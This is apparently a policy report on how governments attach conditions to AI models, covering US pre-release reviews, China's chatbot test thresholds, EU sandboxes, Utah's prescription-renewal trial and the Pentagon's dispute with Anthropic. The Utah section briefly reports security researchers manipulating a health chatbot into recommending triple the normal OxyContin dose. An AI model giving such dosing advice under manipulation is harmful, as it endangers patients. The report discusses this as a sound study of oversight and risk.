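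Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress paper that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one. Conner's main fear is political abuse. An administration could secretly give the newest model to one party's campaign and not the other's, or hold back a company's release while a competitor in which the president's family had invested went ahead. Conner cites no case in which either has happened.

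The circumstantial evidence is that Anthropic was already fighting the administration over a defence contract. If weaker models on general sale could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, controls on Fable alone look selective. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the government had shown it was willing to remove America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly". Ball was complaining about the damage to American AI exports, since a foreign hospital or ministry that buys an American model now has to plan for losing it overnight.

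But some of the evidence points against a political motive. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, raised the alarm. Two weeks later, the government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump committee in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 13. The administration was much rougher with Anthropic, which received a legal order while OpenAI received a request, but it delayed both companies. Security worries probably explain most of what happened, but nobody outside the government can rule out a political motive, because officials have not published their reasons.

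The administration defends the reviews as security work. A White House spokesperson told Axios that officials were strengthening national security, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. The administration's claim that the government does not approve releases is much weaker, because Lutnick wrote in a post that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

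The critics object to the lack of written rules, and few oppose government power over releases as such. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Lawyers dispute whether existing statutes allow these government reviews.

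### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
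2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

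On December 3 the companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any outsider knows whether its controls work.

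The American conditions of 2026 compare as follows:

| Condition | Source | Kind | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test, up to 30 days' early access | June order | Security | No |
| Joint choice of trusted partners | June order | Security, but it decides who benefits first | No |
| No access for foreign nationals | Commerce letter, June 12 | Security | Yes, until June 30 |
| Report risks, coordinate future releases | Commerce letter, June 30 | Security | Indirectly, because the department can restore the controls |
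| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Government request | Security | Not formally |
| Monitoring, audits, board review | September accord | Safety and security | No |

No row lists a public goal, so the American reviews fail the first of the four questions. At the September meeting Trump promised that AI companies would make "massive contributions" to the communities around their data centres, but the accord's four layers cover only safety and security. The Fable controls show that American officials can get an AI product changed within weeks, but they have not yet used this power for a goal such as access for disabled people or better service in rural hospitals.

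### China's question bank

China has the longest record of reviewing AI models before release, and its conditions are partly political. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. Research and internal company tools are exempt. The law calls this step a filing, but it works as a permit because a company cannot lawfully launch without completing it.

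A technical document of February 2024 set out what companies must test, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under "core socialist values", which includes subversion and harm to the national image but also terrorism and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, seven concern rights such as privacy, five concern commercial misconduct, and two concern reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. Testing for most of these risks would be an ordinary safety condition in any country.

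The political conditions work because they set numerical thresholds. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The company also needs two other sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture.

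The second set prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything political. If a user asks how China's legislature works, for example, the model has to give an answer that the regulator accepts, so the company must train it to give approved answers as well as to refuse.

Officials also test the models themselves. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed only after months of guessing and adjusting. Officials therefore keep some discretion despite the published pass marks. Many services still get approved, and the regulator had registered 302 by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025.

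Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, political scientists who study Chinese censorship, asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused under 3 percent. Some of the gap could come from training on already censored Chinese internet text. But Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question, which suggests that the companies also shaped the answers on purpose. Their study cannot separate the effect of the permit from that of older censorship laws, which would have made the companies cautious anyway.

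China's system therefore passes on the first three questions, because the government wrote its goal as a binding condition, companies met it, and the products changed. For the fourth question, the best evidence comes from abroad. The example of the two car designs suggested that AI companies would meet a local condition by making a local version. DeepSeek instead published models that kept much of the political training. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that these models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it compared them with.

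DeepSeek had little reason to make a separate version for foreign users, since a foreign programmer who wants help with code loses almost nothing if the model will not discuss Tiananmen Square. A government's condition can spread abroad in a product when foreign buyers hardly notice it, but others may be able to remove it. Within weeks of DeepSeek's best-known release, in early 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained the model to answer the censored questions and published the result. Nothing suggests that the rules held back the models' general abilities, which are months behind the American frontier largely for lack of chips.

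The case is an awkward precedent for supporters of steering. China's government would call its political conditions a public goal, and they succeeded through features that a wheelchair-access rule could also use, such as published pass marks, a test before launch and a ban on selling without it. The conditions were also easier to meet than most access rules, because changing what a chatbot says about history takes some training and testing, while a car that can secure a wheelchair without help requires new machinery.

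### Europe's sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to run at least one regulatory sandbox for AI. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to move the deadline from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027. Spain selected 12 AI systems for its sandbox in 2025, in fields including employment, essential services and medical diagnosis, and published compliance guides based on the work.

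A company in a sandbox gets advice from the regulator and a report that it can later use as evidence of compliance. If it follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it faces no fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm it does to other people. The conditions mostly concern safety, since the sandbox is meant to help a company meet the Act's requirements before launch.

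Article 59 is different, because it offers data in exchange for a public purpose. Suppose a hospital has collected thousands of scans to treat its patients and a company wants to use them to train a tumour detector. Data protection law limits the use of personal data for a new purpose. Article 59 allows it inside a sandbox if the system serves a substantial public interest in one of five areas:

- public safety and health
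- the environment and climate
- sustainable energy
- safe transport and critical infrastructure
- public administration and services

The company must also show that anonymous or artificial data would not be good enough. It has to keep the scans in an isolated system, make no decisions about the patients based on them, and delete them at the end. An advertising company could not get the same scans this way.

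This is the clearest public-goal condition in any of these regimes, and it is binding. But it tests a project's purpose only at the start. The company could finish its tumour detector, price it too high for most public hospitals, and still meet every term. A stronger version would require the company to offer the finished product to public hospitals at an agreed price, in line with Mazzucato and Rodrik's list of conditions for public support.

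Article 59 could affect later development. Richer police data helped Chinese facial recognition firms produce more commercial software, and a European company could also keep what it learned, because the deletion rule covers the data but not the trained model. However, the Chinese firms worked with data from whole cities, while a sandbox project may involve one hospital.

The best evidence on sandboxes and investment comes from British finance. Economists including Giulio Cornelli and Leonardo Gambacorta, of the Bank for International Settlements, found that young financial companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the regulator's sandbox than similar companies that had not yet entered. Investors seem to see acceptance as a sign of quality. If the same holds for AI, a regulator could draw money towards a public goal by admitting products that serve it, even without setting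 a condition.

### Utah's agreements

Utah relaxes its rules for one company at a time. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements that last up to 12 months and can be extended. The state may cap a company's fines or give it time to fix a violation before penalizing it. In return, the company accepts safeguards and reports data.

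The best-known agreement, which Utah announced in January 2026, is with Doctronic, a health start-up. Its software renews prescriptions for $4 each, without a doctor deciding on every renewal. It covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions, and only if a doctor has already prescribed them. The agreement excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software may act alone. Doctronic also had to take out malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

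These are safety conditions, but the state also wanted the trial to help patients who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment, because they often stop taking it. Doctronic must report on how promptly patients get renewals, whether they keep taking their medicine, what it costs them and whether anyone comes to harm. The agreement sets no targets for access or cost. California's robotaxi permits likewise made companies report on public goals without requiring them to achieve any.

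The early results support a trial more than a general permission. Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its software had agreed with doctors on the treatment plan in 496 of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2 percent). But the company chose the test, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. The review of 250 renewals is more relevant but still small. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That rate would be tolerable if the errors were late refills of allergy tablets, but alarming if they involved blood thinners.

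Researchers at the security company Mindgard later got Doctronic's public chatbot to recommend triple the normal dose of the opioid OxyContin. The Utah trial does not cover opioids, so this could not have produced a prescription there. But it showed that the trial's safety depends much more on the fixed list of medicines than on the software's judgement.

An earlier project had a clearer effect, although on the law. The office began with mental health, signed an agreement with ElizaChat, a start-up with a chatbot for teenagers, and studied such products more widely. In 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI and bars their makers from selling users' health information. The state gained experience while few people in Utah depended on the products, which is the kind of learning that Collingridge's dilemma makes valuable.

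Relaxing a rule can influence a technology more directly than adding one. While state law required a professional to decide on prescription renewals, companies had little reason to perfect software that renews them on its own. Utah's exemption gave one company a market for it. The state's AI office therefore has a small influence on what gets developed each time it picks a subject or an applicant, whatever terms it sets. Utah has only about 1 percent of the American population, so whether developers elsewhere follow depends on how many other states allow the product.

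Utah can ask for more when Doctronic's short agreement expires. By then the state will have a year of data on who used the service, and it could make an extension depend on a result, such as a minimum share of prescription renewals going to patients in counties with few doctors. Doctronic would have good reason to accept, because without the agreement the ordinary law would apply again and the product would have to stop.

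## Documents and cases: conditions on AI contracts, computing power and data centres

Utah can bargain with Doctronic because the company needs the state's permission to renew prescriptions there. A government can also set terms for companies that want its contracts, computers or land, even if they don't need its permission to operate. The United States has recently tried to use contracts to influence AI models' politics and to remove limits on their military use.

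### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), signed on July 23, sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to keep out.

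The neutrality principle is a political condition, like China's rules for chatbots, but it is much weaker because a company that fails to meet it loses only federal customers. The order also lets vendors meet the principle by disclosing their instructions to the model or their test results.

The order's best-known example of the problem was an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Google's Gemini did this in February 2024, and public embarrassment led Google to pause the feature within days, 17 months before the order.

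The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, turned the principles into contract terms in December 2025. Its director's memo, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask every vendor for at least:

- an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
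- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Large developers already publish most of what the budget office's memo requires, so a vendor can comply without changing its model. Officials can learn very little about political bias from an acceptable use policy. Agencies may ask for more, including the vendor's bias tests, its content filters and any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. But the memo exempts national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

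Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) issued its mandatory policy in May.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, so its standard terms apply across much of the government. Its first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), was far more demanding than the budget office's memo. The draft gave the government a licence to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose", barred the model from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, and allowed only American AI. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model to stop it from refusing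 requests.

In June GSA withdrew the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Companies still objected. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics in Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause took effect on October 19. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it softened or dropped some terms but gave the government a freer hand to suspend a model:

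| Term | First draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to make the system truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective |
| Political neutrality | No partisan judgements built into answers | Dropped, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a model after termination for breach | Vendor pays all reasonable costs | Vendor pays at most 25 percent of the order |

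The GSA's AI contract clause applies to chatbots, AI agents and office software with a language model as a material feature, if they handle government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that makes answers more biased or less truthful. On a $400,000 order, a vendor that breaks the terms would pay no more than $100,000 towards replacing its model.

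No developer is publicly known to have changed a model because of the order, the memo or the clause. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in October and November 2025, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. But GPT-5 came out two weeks after the order, too soon for it to have shaped the model's training, and Anthropic had been training its Claude models to be even-handed since early 2024. Both companies sell to people of every political view, so they had a commercial reason to do this work anyway.

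Government demand has changed models in a different way. Anthropic makes a separate family of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. Claude Gov is like the side version in the example of the two car designs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

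The Pentagon wanted the right to use AI models for anything lawful. In July 2025 it had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding.

These limits had not previously troubled the department, which gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Talks over a wider rollout of Claude began in the autumn of 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every AI contract must permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, warning that he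 would otherwise label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services.

Anthropic refused. On the 27th, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation in March was narrower and kept Anthropic's products out of national security systems.

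Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable its model in the middle of a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and it is undisputed that Amodei told the department the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*,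 arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the written prohibitions on a model the Pentagon had already installed. It could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The remaining risk was that Anthropic could train the next model to refuse more. That was a good reason to choose another supplier, but not to treat Anthropic as a possible saboteur. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", and officials later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

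Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, the California court set aside the designation made under a 2010 law about an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system. It also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working for the government, whatever their motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would shape each of them. Judge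 Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings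 in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

In October the General Services Administration (GSA) expanded its agreement with Anthropic, which gives agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson (2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

The Pentagon was trying to remove limits that Anthropic had set, so its demand was not a steering condition. The case still shows how much pressure a buyer can apply through a contract. Anthropic gave evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business, far more than the agreement was worth, but it kept both limits. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break, so the military did not have to go without a frontier model. The larger effect may be on other companies, which now know how much business they could lose by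 refusing. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice.

### European clauses and the AI Now Institute

The European Union's model clauses for buying AI require suppliers to provide much more evidence than the American terms do. They grew out of contract terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published a full set in 2023 and revised it in March 2025. One version covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one covers the rest.

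If a city buys software that ranks applications for housing benefit, the high-risk clauses require the supplier to manage the system's risks, document the data it used, keep logs, let an official override the ranking, and help the city explain a decision to the person affected. GSA's clause applies only to language models, focuses on government data and factual answers, and gives an applicant who loses a benefit no right to an explanation.

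These are mostly safety conditions, because they protect people from errors and discrimination. They could still change a product, since a supplier cannot explain a ranking if its software gives no reasons. But the clauses are voluntary, and a city must add its own terms on price, ownership and liability. There is little public evidence of how many buyers use them or whether any supplier has redesigned its software because of them. As with permits, suppliers would have a stronger reason to redesign if several large cities adopted the same text.

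The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, wants conditions that companies cannot negotiate away. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which it proposed with two other groups in 2023, would require developers to show that their systems are not harmful and would replace voluntary promises with clear prohibitions. The essays in its 2024 collection, *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy*, argue that public money for AI should carry binding social and environmental terms.

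AI Now is right that soft terms are easy to satisfy, as the American documentation list shows. Its proposals offer less guidance on what a government should do if the best supplier refuses strict terms. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, but a hospital that depends on one company's software may have no other supplier. Strict terms therefore work best when the buyer can choose among several suppliers or has built its own alternative, which is one argument for public computing.

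### Public computing power

India, Britain, the United States and the European Union all give researchers or small companies access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. The programmes differ mainly in what they require in return.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What they give in return | Capacity | Models or research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies | A subsidised hourly fee; some model developers may also give the state shares | About 38,000 chips by late 2025 | Sarvam's models for 22 Indian languages |
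| UK AI Research Resource | UK researchers and smaller companies, by competition | Reports on results; access is free | About 6,500 chips, mostly at Bristol | Research projects, including a Welsh-language model |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | US researchers and teachers, some small firms with federal research grants | Open publication, for most projects | Shares of federal supercomputers and donated cloud services | Hundreds of mostly small projects |
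| EU AI factories | Start-ups and small firms, with separate calls for researchers | Reports on results; some competitions have required openness | 19 sites; the largest machine has about 24,000 chips | Models for smaller European languages |

India has made the most deliberate attempt to steer AI. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, and the mission charges users less than a dollar per chip-hour on average. The government sought proposals for models trained on Indian data and suited to Indian languages and problems, and gave the start-up Sarvam the use of 4,096 advanced chips for six months. Sarvam released two models for anyone to download in early 2026. It had been building Indian-language models since before the award, so the chips probably made its models larger without changing their direction.

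The clearest European example is a 2024 EU competition for computing time on machines that now belong to the AI factory network. Each of the four winners received two million chip-hours and in return had to release its models openly for non-commercial use or publish its findings. The Latvian company Tilde used its award to train a model that gives extra weight to smaller European languages. The terms were easy to check, and companies that disliked them could choose not to apply.

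University College London, Bangor University and the chipmaker Nvidia developed Britain's Welsh-language model by adapting a model that Nvidia supplied. The American pilot, which began in 2024, relies partly on gifts from companies, including $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. The pilot lets more people study AI, and its organisers ask for open research, but they set no goal for what the research should achieve.

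None of this gives a government much influence over frontier developers. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. A start-up on the EU's middle tier can get up to 50,000 chip-hours, about one six-hundredth of that. Sarvam's award is nearly 18 million chip-hours. Bristol's Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips of similar power, would need almost eight months to train Meta's model, running nothing else.

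Frontier developers have gained access to more computing power since 2024. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's AI chips, about 26 times India's entire pool, though the chips are of different types. The EU plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, but none is running. A frontier developer will not change its plans to get time on a machine so much smaller than its own.

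Governments have strong leverage over small developers, because many of them could not train a model without a grant of computing power. Governments can therefore realistically require them to make their models open or support a neglected language. But as Tan and colleagues argued about earlier European grants, spreading computing power among many teams leaves each with too little to compete. A government has to choose between supporting many modest models that serve particular communities and one expensive attempt at a frontier model.

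### Terms for data centres

Frontier developers need land, water and a connection to the electricity grid to build data centres, so they cannot avoid dealing with governments. In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for very large AI data centres. Developers would have had to pay the full cost, bring enough new clean power to match what they used, meet labour standards and buy some American-made chips. The order also provided for security evaluations of models developed on the sites.

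Only that last term, a security condition, concerned the AI itself. Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, the day he signed the order on "woke AI", and told agencies to speed up permits for data centres instead. No developer had leased a site under Biden's terms, so nobody knows whether companies would have accepted them. The Energy Department still offered land at four of its sites.

By 2026 voters were worried about electricity bills. On March 4 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to provide or buy new generating capacity for their data centres, to pay for the grid upgrades they cause, and to pay for the power set aside for them even if they do not use it. The pledge also covers local hiring and the use of backup generators in emergencies. It has no penalties and does not cover what the data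 centres compute.

Utilities and state regulators can make the same promises enforceable. In December 2025, Michigan regulators approved power contracts for a data centre in Saline Township that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. The contracts require the customer to pay for at least 80 percent of the power it has reserved for 19 years, even if it uses less. This makes households less likely to have to cover the costs if demand for AI falls.

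The same project also has local terms, which the township can enforce in court. In September 2025 the township's board refused to rezone farmland for the project. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township settled within weeks. The settlement, a consent judgment, works as the project's local permit. It limits noise, requires a cooling system that reuses its water and keeps part of the site as open land. Related also agreed to pay about $14 million, most of it to local fire departments and the rest to farmland preservation and a community fund.

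That is about 0.2 percent of a project the state valued at more than $7 billion. The township got little partly because it was negotiating as a defendant. A larger city with its own lawyers and a site the developer badly wanted could ask for more. Still, every term concerns the building and its neighbours, so OpenAI can train the same models there that it would have trained anywhere else.

A rough calculation suggests that energy terms would do little to steer developers toward models that use less power. If a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $40 billion, including its chips, and the owner spreads that cost over five years, it comes to $8 billion a year. Running it at full power all year at $70 per megawatt-hour costs about $0.6 billion, so doubling the price of electricity would add only about 7 percent to the total. Developers already have a much larger reason to save computing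 time, because the chips are so expensive.

If the owner has already bought the chips, a month's wait for approval wastes about $0.7 billion, more than the year's electricity bill. Officials can therefore offer the owner far more by approving a grid connection quickly than by lowering the electricity rate.

### Where governments had the most leverage

| Question | Contracts | Public computing | Data centres |
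|---|---|---|---|
| Was the goal a binding condition? | Yes for accuracy in GSA's clause; the neutrality rule is gone from it | Yes in some awards, for openness or language | Yes in local permits and power contracts; no in the pledge |
| Was it met? | Unknown, because agencies have published no test results | Yes in the clearest cases, such as Tilde's | Too early to tell |
| Did the product change? | No known case from the new terms; Claude Gov is a side version | Yes, though the developers already leaned that way | Buildings and power supply changed, but not the AI |
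| Did later development change? | No evidence | Possibly, for a few neglected languages | No evidence |

Governments most clearly influenced what developers built through public computing, but only among developers too small to matter at the frontier. The Pentagon had the most power to hurt a frontier developer and still did not get the terms it wanted. The statistical studies show a similar pattern. China's police held data that their suppliers could not easily get elsewhere, while US federal agencies are one group of customers among many.

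Data centres are the largest unused opportunity, because the companies most able to refuse a government contract are also in the greatest hurry for power. In return for supplying it quickly, a state could require each new site to reserve some computing time for public goals. If each chip and its cooling need about two kilowatts, a one-gigawatt data centre holds around 500,000 chips. One percent would be 5,000, nearly as many as Britain has in its Isambard-AI supercomputer. Universities or hospitals could use them to build tools that the developer would not. The developer's own models would probably stay the same, and it might build elsewhere if several other states offered power just as quickly without the condition.

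## Legal analysis: which conditions a government may attach

A developer required to reserve one percent of a data centre's chips for hospitals could challenge the requirement in court as unrelated to the building. American courts have a test for such challenges because landowners have been bringing them against building permit conditions since the 1980s.

### The rule for land permits

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A city that wants a strip of someone's beach must therefore buy it. It could avoid paying by demanding the strip in exchange for a building permit. The Supreme Court has limited such demands in four cases.

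In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission agreed on condition that the public could walk along the family's part of the beach. Its reason was that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court accepted that the commission could protect the view, but found that a path along the sand would not help people on the road see the ocean. It held that a condition must have an "essential nexus", or direct connection, with the harm that would justify refusing the permit.

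*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government may demand in return for a permit. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge a plumbing shop in Oregon and pave its car park. The city demanded about a tenth of the land for a public greenway beside a creek and a bicycle path. Both demands had some connection with the project, since paving increases flooding and a bigger shop attracts more cars. But the city had shown only that the path could offset some of the added traffic, not that it was likely to. The Court required the city to show "rough proportionality" between its conditions and the project's effects.

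*Koontz* (2013) extended the rule to demands for money and to cases where officials deny a permit because the applicant rejects a condition. In *Sheetz* (2024), a California county required a man to pay $23,420 for road improvements before he could put a prefabricated house on his land. The state courts had exempted the fee from the rule because elected legislators had set it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that exemption, but left open whether a standard fee must fit each project as closely as a condition that officials negotiate with one owner.

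### Two conditions on a robotaxi permit

Suppose a city that licenses robotaxis has 2,000 ordinary taxis, of which 200 can carry a passenger in a wheelchair. It expects robotaxis to take a quarter of the trade and put 50 accessible taxis out of business. A permit that requires the company to run 50 accessible cars would pass both parts of the land test, because it replaces the accessible rides lost to robotaxis. A requirement of 500 would be ten times the loss and would probably fail on proportionality.

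Suppose the permit also requires the company to give the city's schools free use of its parent company's chatbot. The chatbot might help pupils, but robotaxis don't harm schools, so this condition would have no nexus, even if the gift were small.

The land rule allows a city to make a company repair damage, but gives little support to a condition that would leave people better off than before. If a city had never had an accessible taxi, for example, robotaxis would take nothing from wheelchair users. The city could not then use harm to justify requiring accessible robotaxis, even though wheelchair users there would need them most.

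The rule would probably not apply to the access condition. Courts apply it to demands that would count as taking property if the government made them outright, such as a demand for land or for money tied to a particular plot. Telling a company how to equip its cars is ordinary regulation. Judges usually uphold such regulation if it has any rational basis, so even the requirement of 500 cars might survive.

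The chatbot is harder to classify because the city would be acquiring something valuable. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require a pesticide maker to submit test data, which the government could then use and disclose, as a condition of registering its products. But in *Horne* (2015), it refused to let the government demand part of farmers' raisin crop in return for permission to sell the rest. An AI regulator that asked for safety test results could rely on *Monsanto*. A demand for free software or computing time looks more like the one the Court rejected in *Horne*.

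The rule for land permits applies directly to data centres, because a building permit is a land permit. A township can make the developer pay for the power lines, water treatment and fire protection that the site needs. A permit condition demanding one percent of the chips would probably fail. A state would be safer asking for the chips in return for a benefit the developer could do without, such as a tax break or a plot of public land. A faster grid connection would be such a benefit if the state hired extra staff to provide it, but a threat if officials slowed down everyone who refused.

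### Government as regulator and as buyer

Governments have more freedom when they buy than when they regulate, but courts check whether a purchasing condition is really a form of regulation. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. In *Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the policy because the state was punishing conduct unconnected with the goods it bought, and Congress had given that job to a federal board. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), a Massachusetts agency required every contractor on a harbour clean-up to accept a union agreement that ruled out strikes. The Court allowed this because a private owner might want the same thing, and the term covered only that project.

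A court has already used this distinction to decide a dispute over clean-vehicle rules. Air regulators in the Los Angeles area required operators of fleets, including buses, refuse lorries and taxis, to choose cleaner models when they bought new vehicles. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the federal Clean Air Act can override such purchase rules. Three years later an appeals court upheld the rules for state and local government fleets because those governments were deciding what to buy for themselves, a defence that did not cover private taxi fleets.

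By the same reasoning, a public hospital could require its diagnostic software to work for blind staff. A state that refused to buy from any company that had replaced workers with AI anywhere in the country would more closely resemble Wisconsin in *Gould*. But that decision applies only in areas that Congress has already regulated. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so there is currently less federal law for a state's AI purchasing terms to conflict with.

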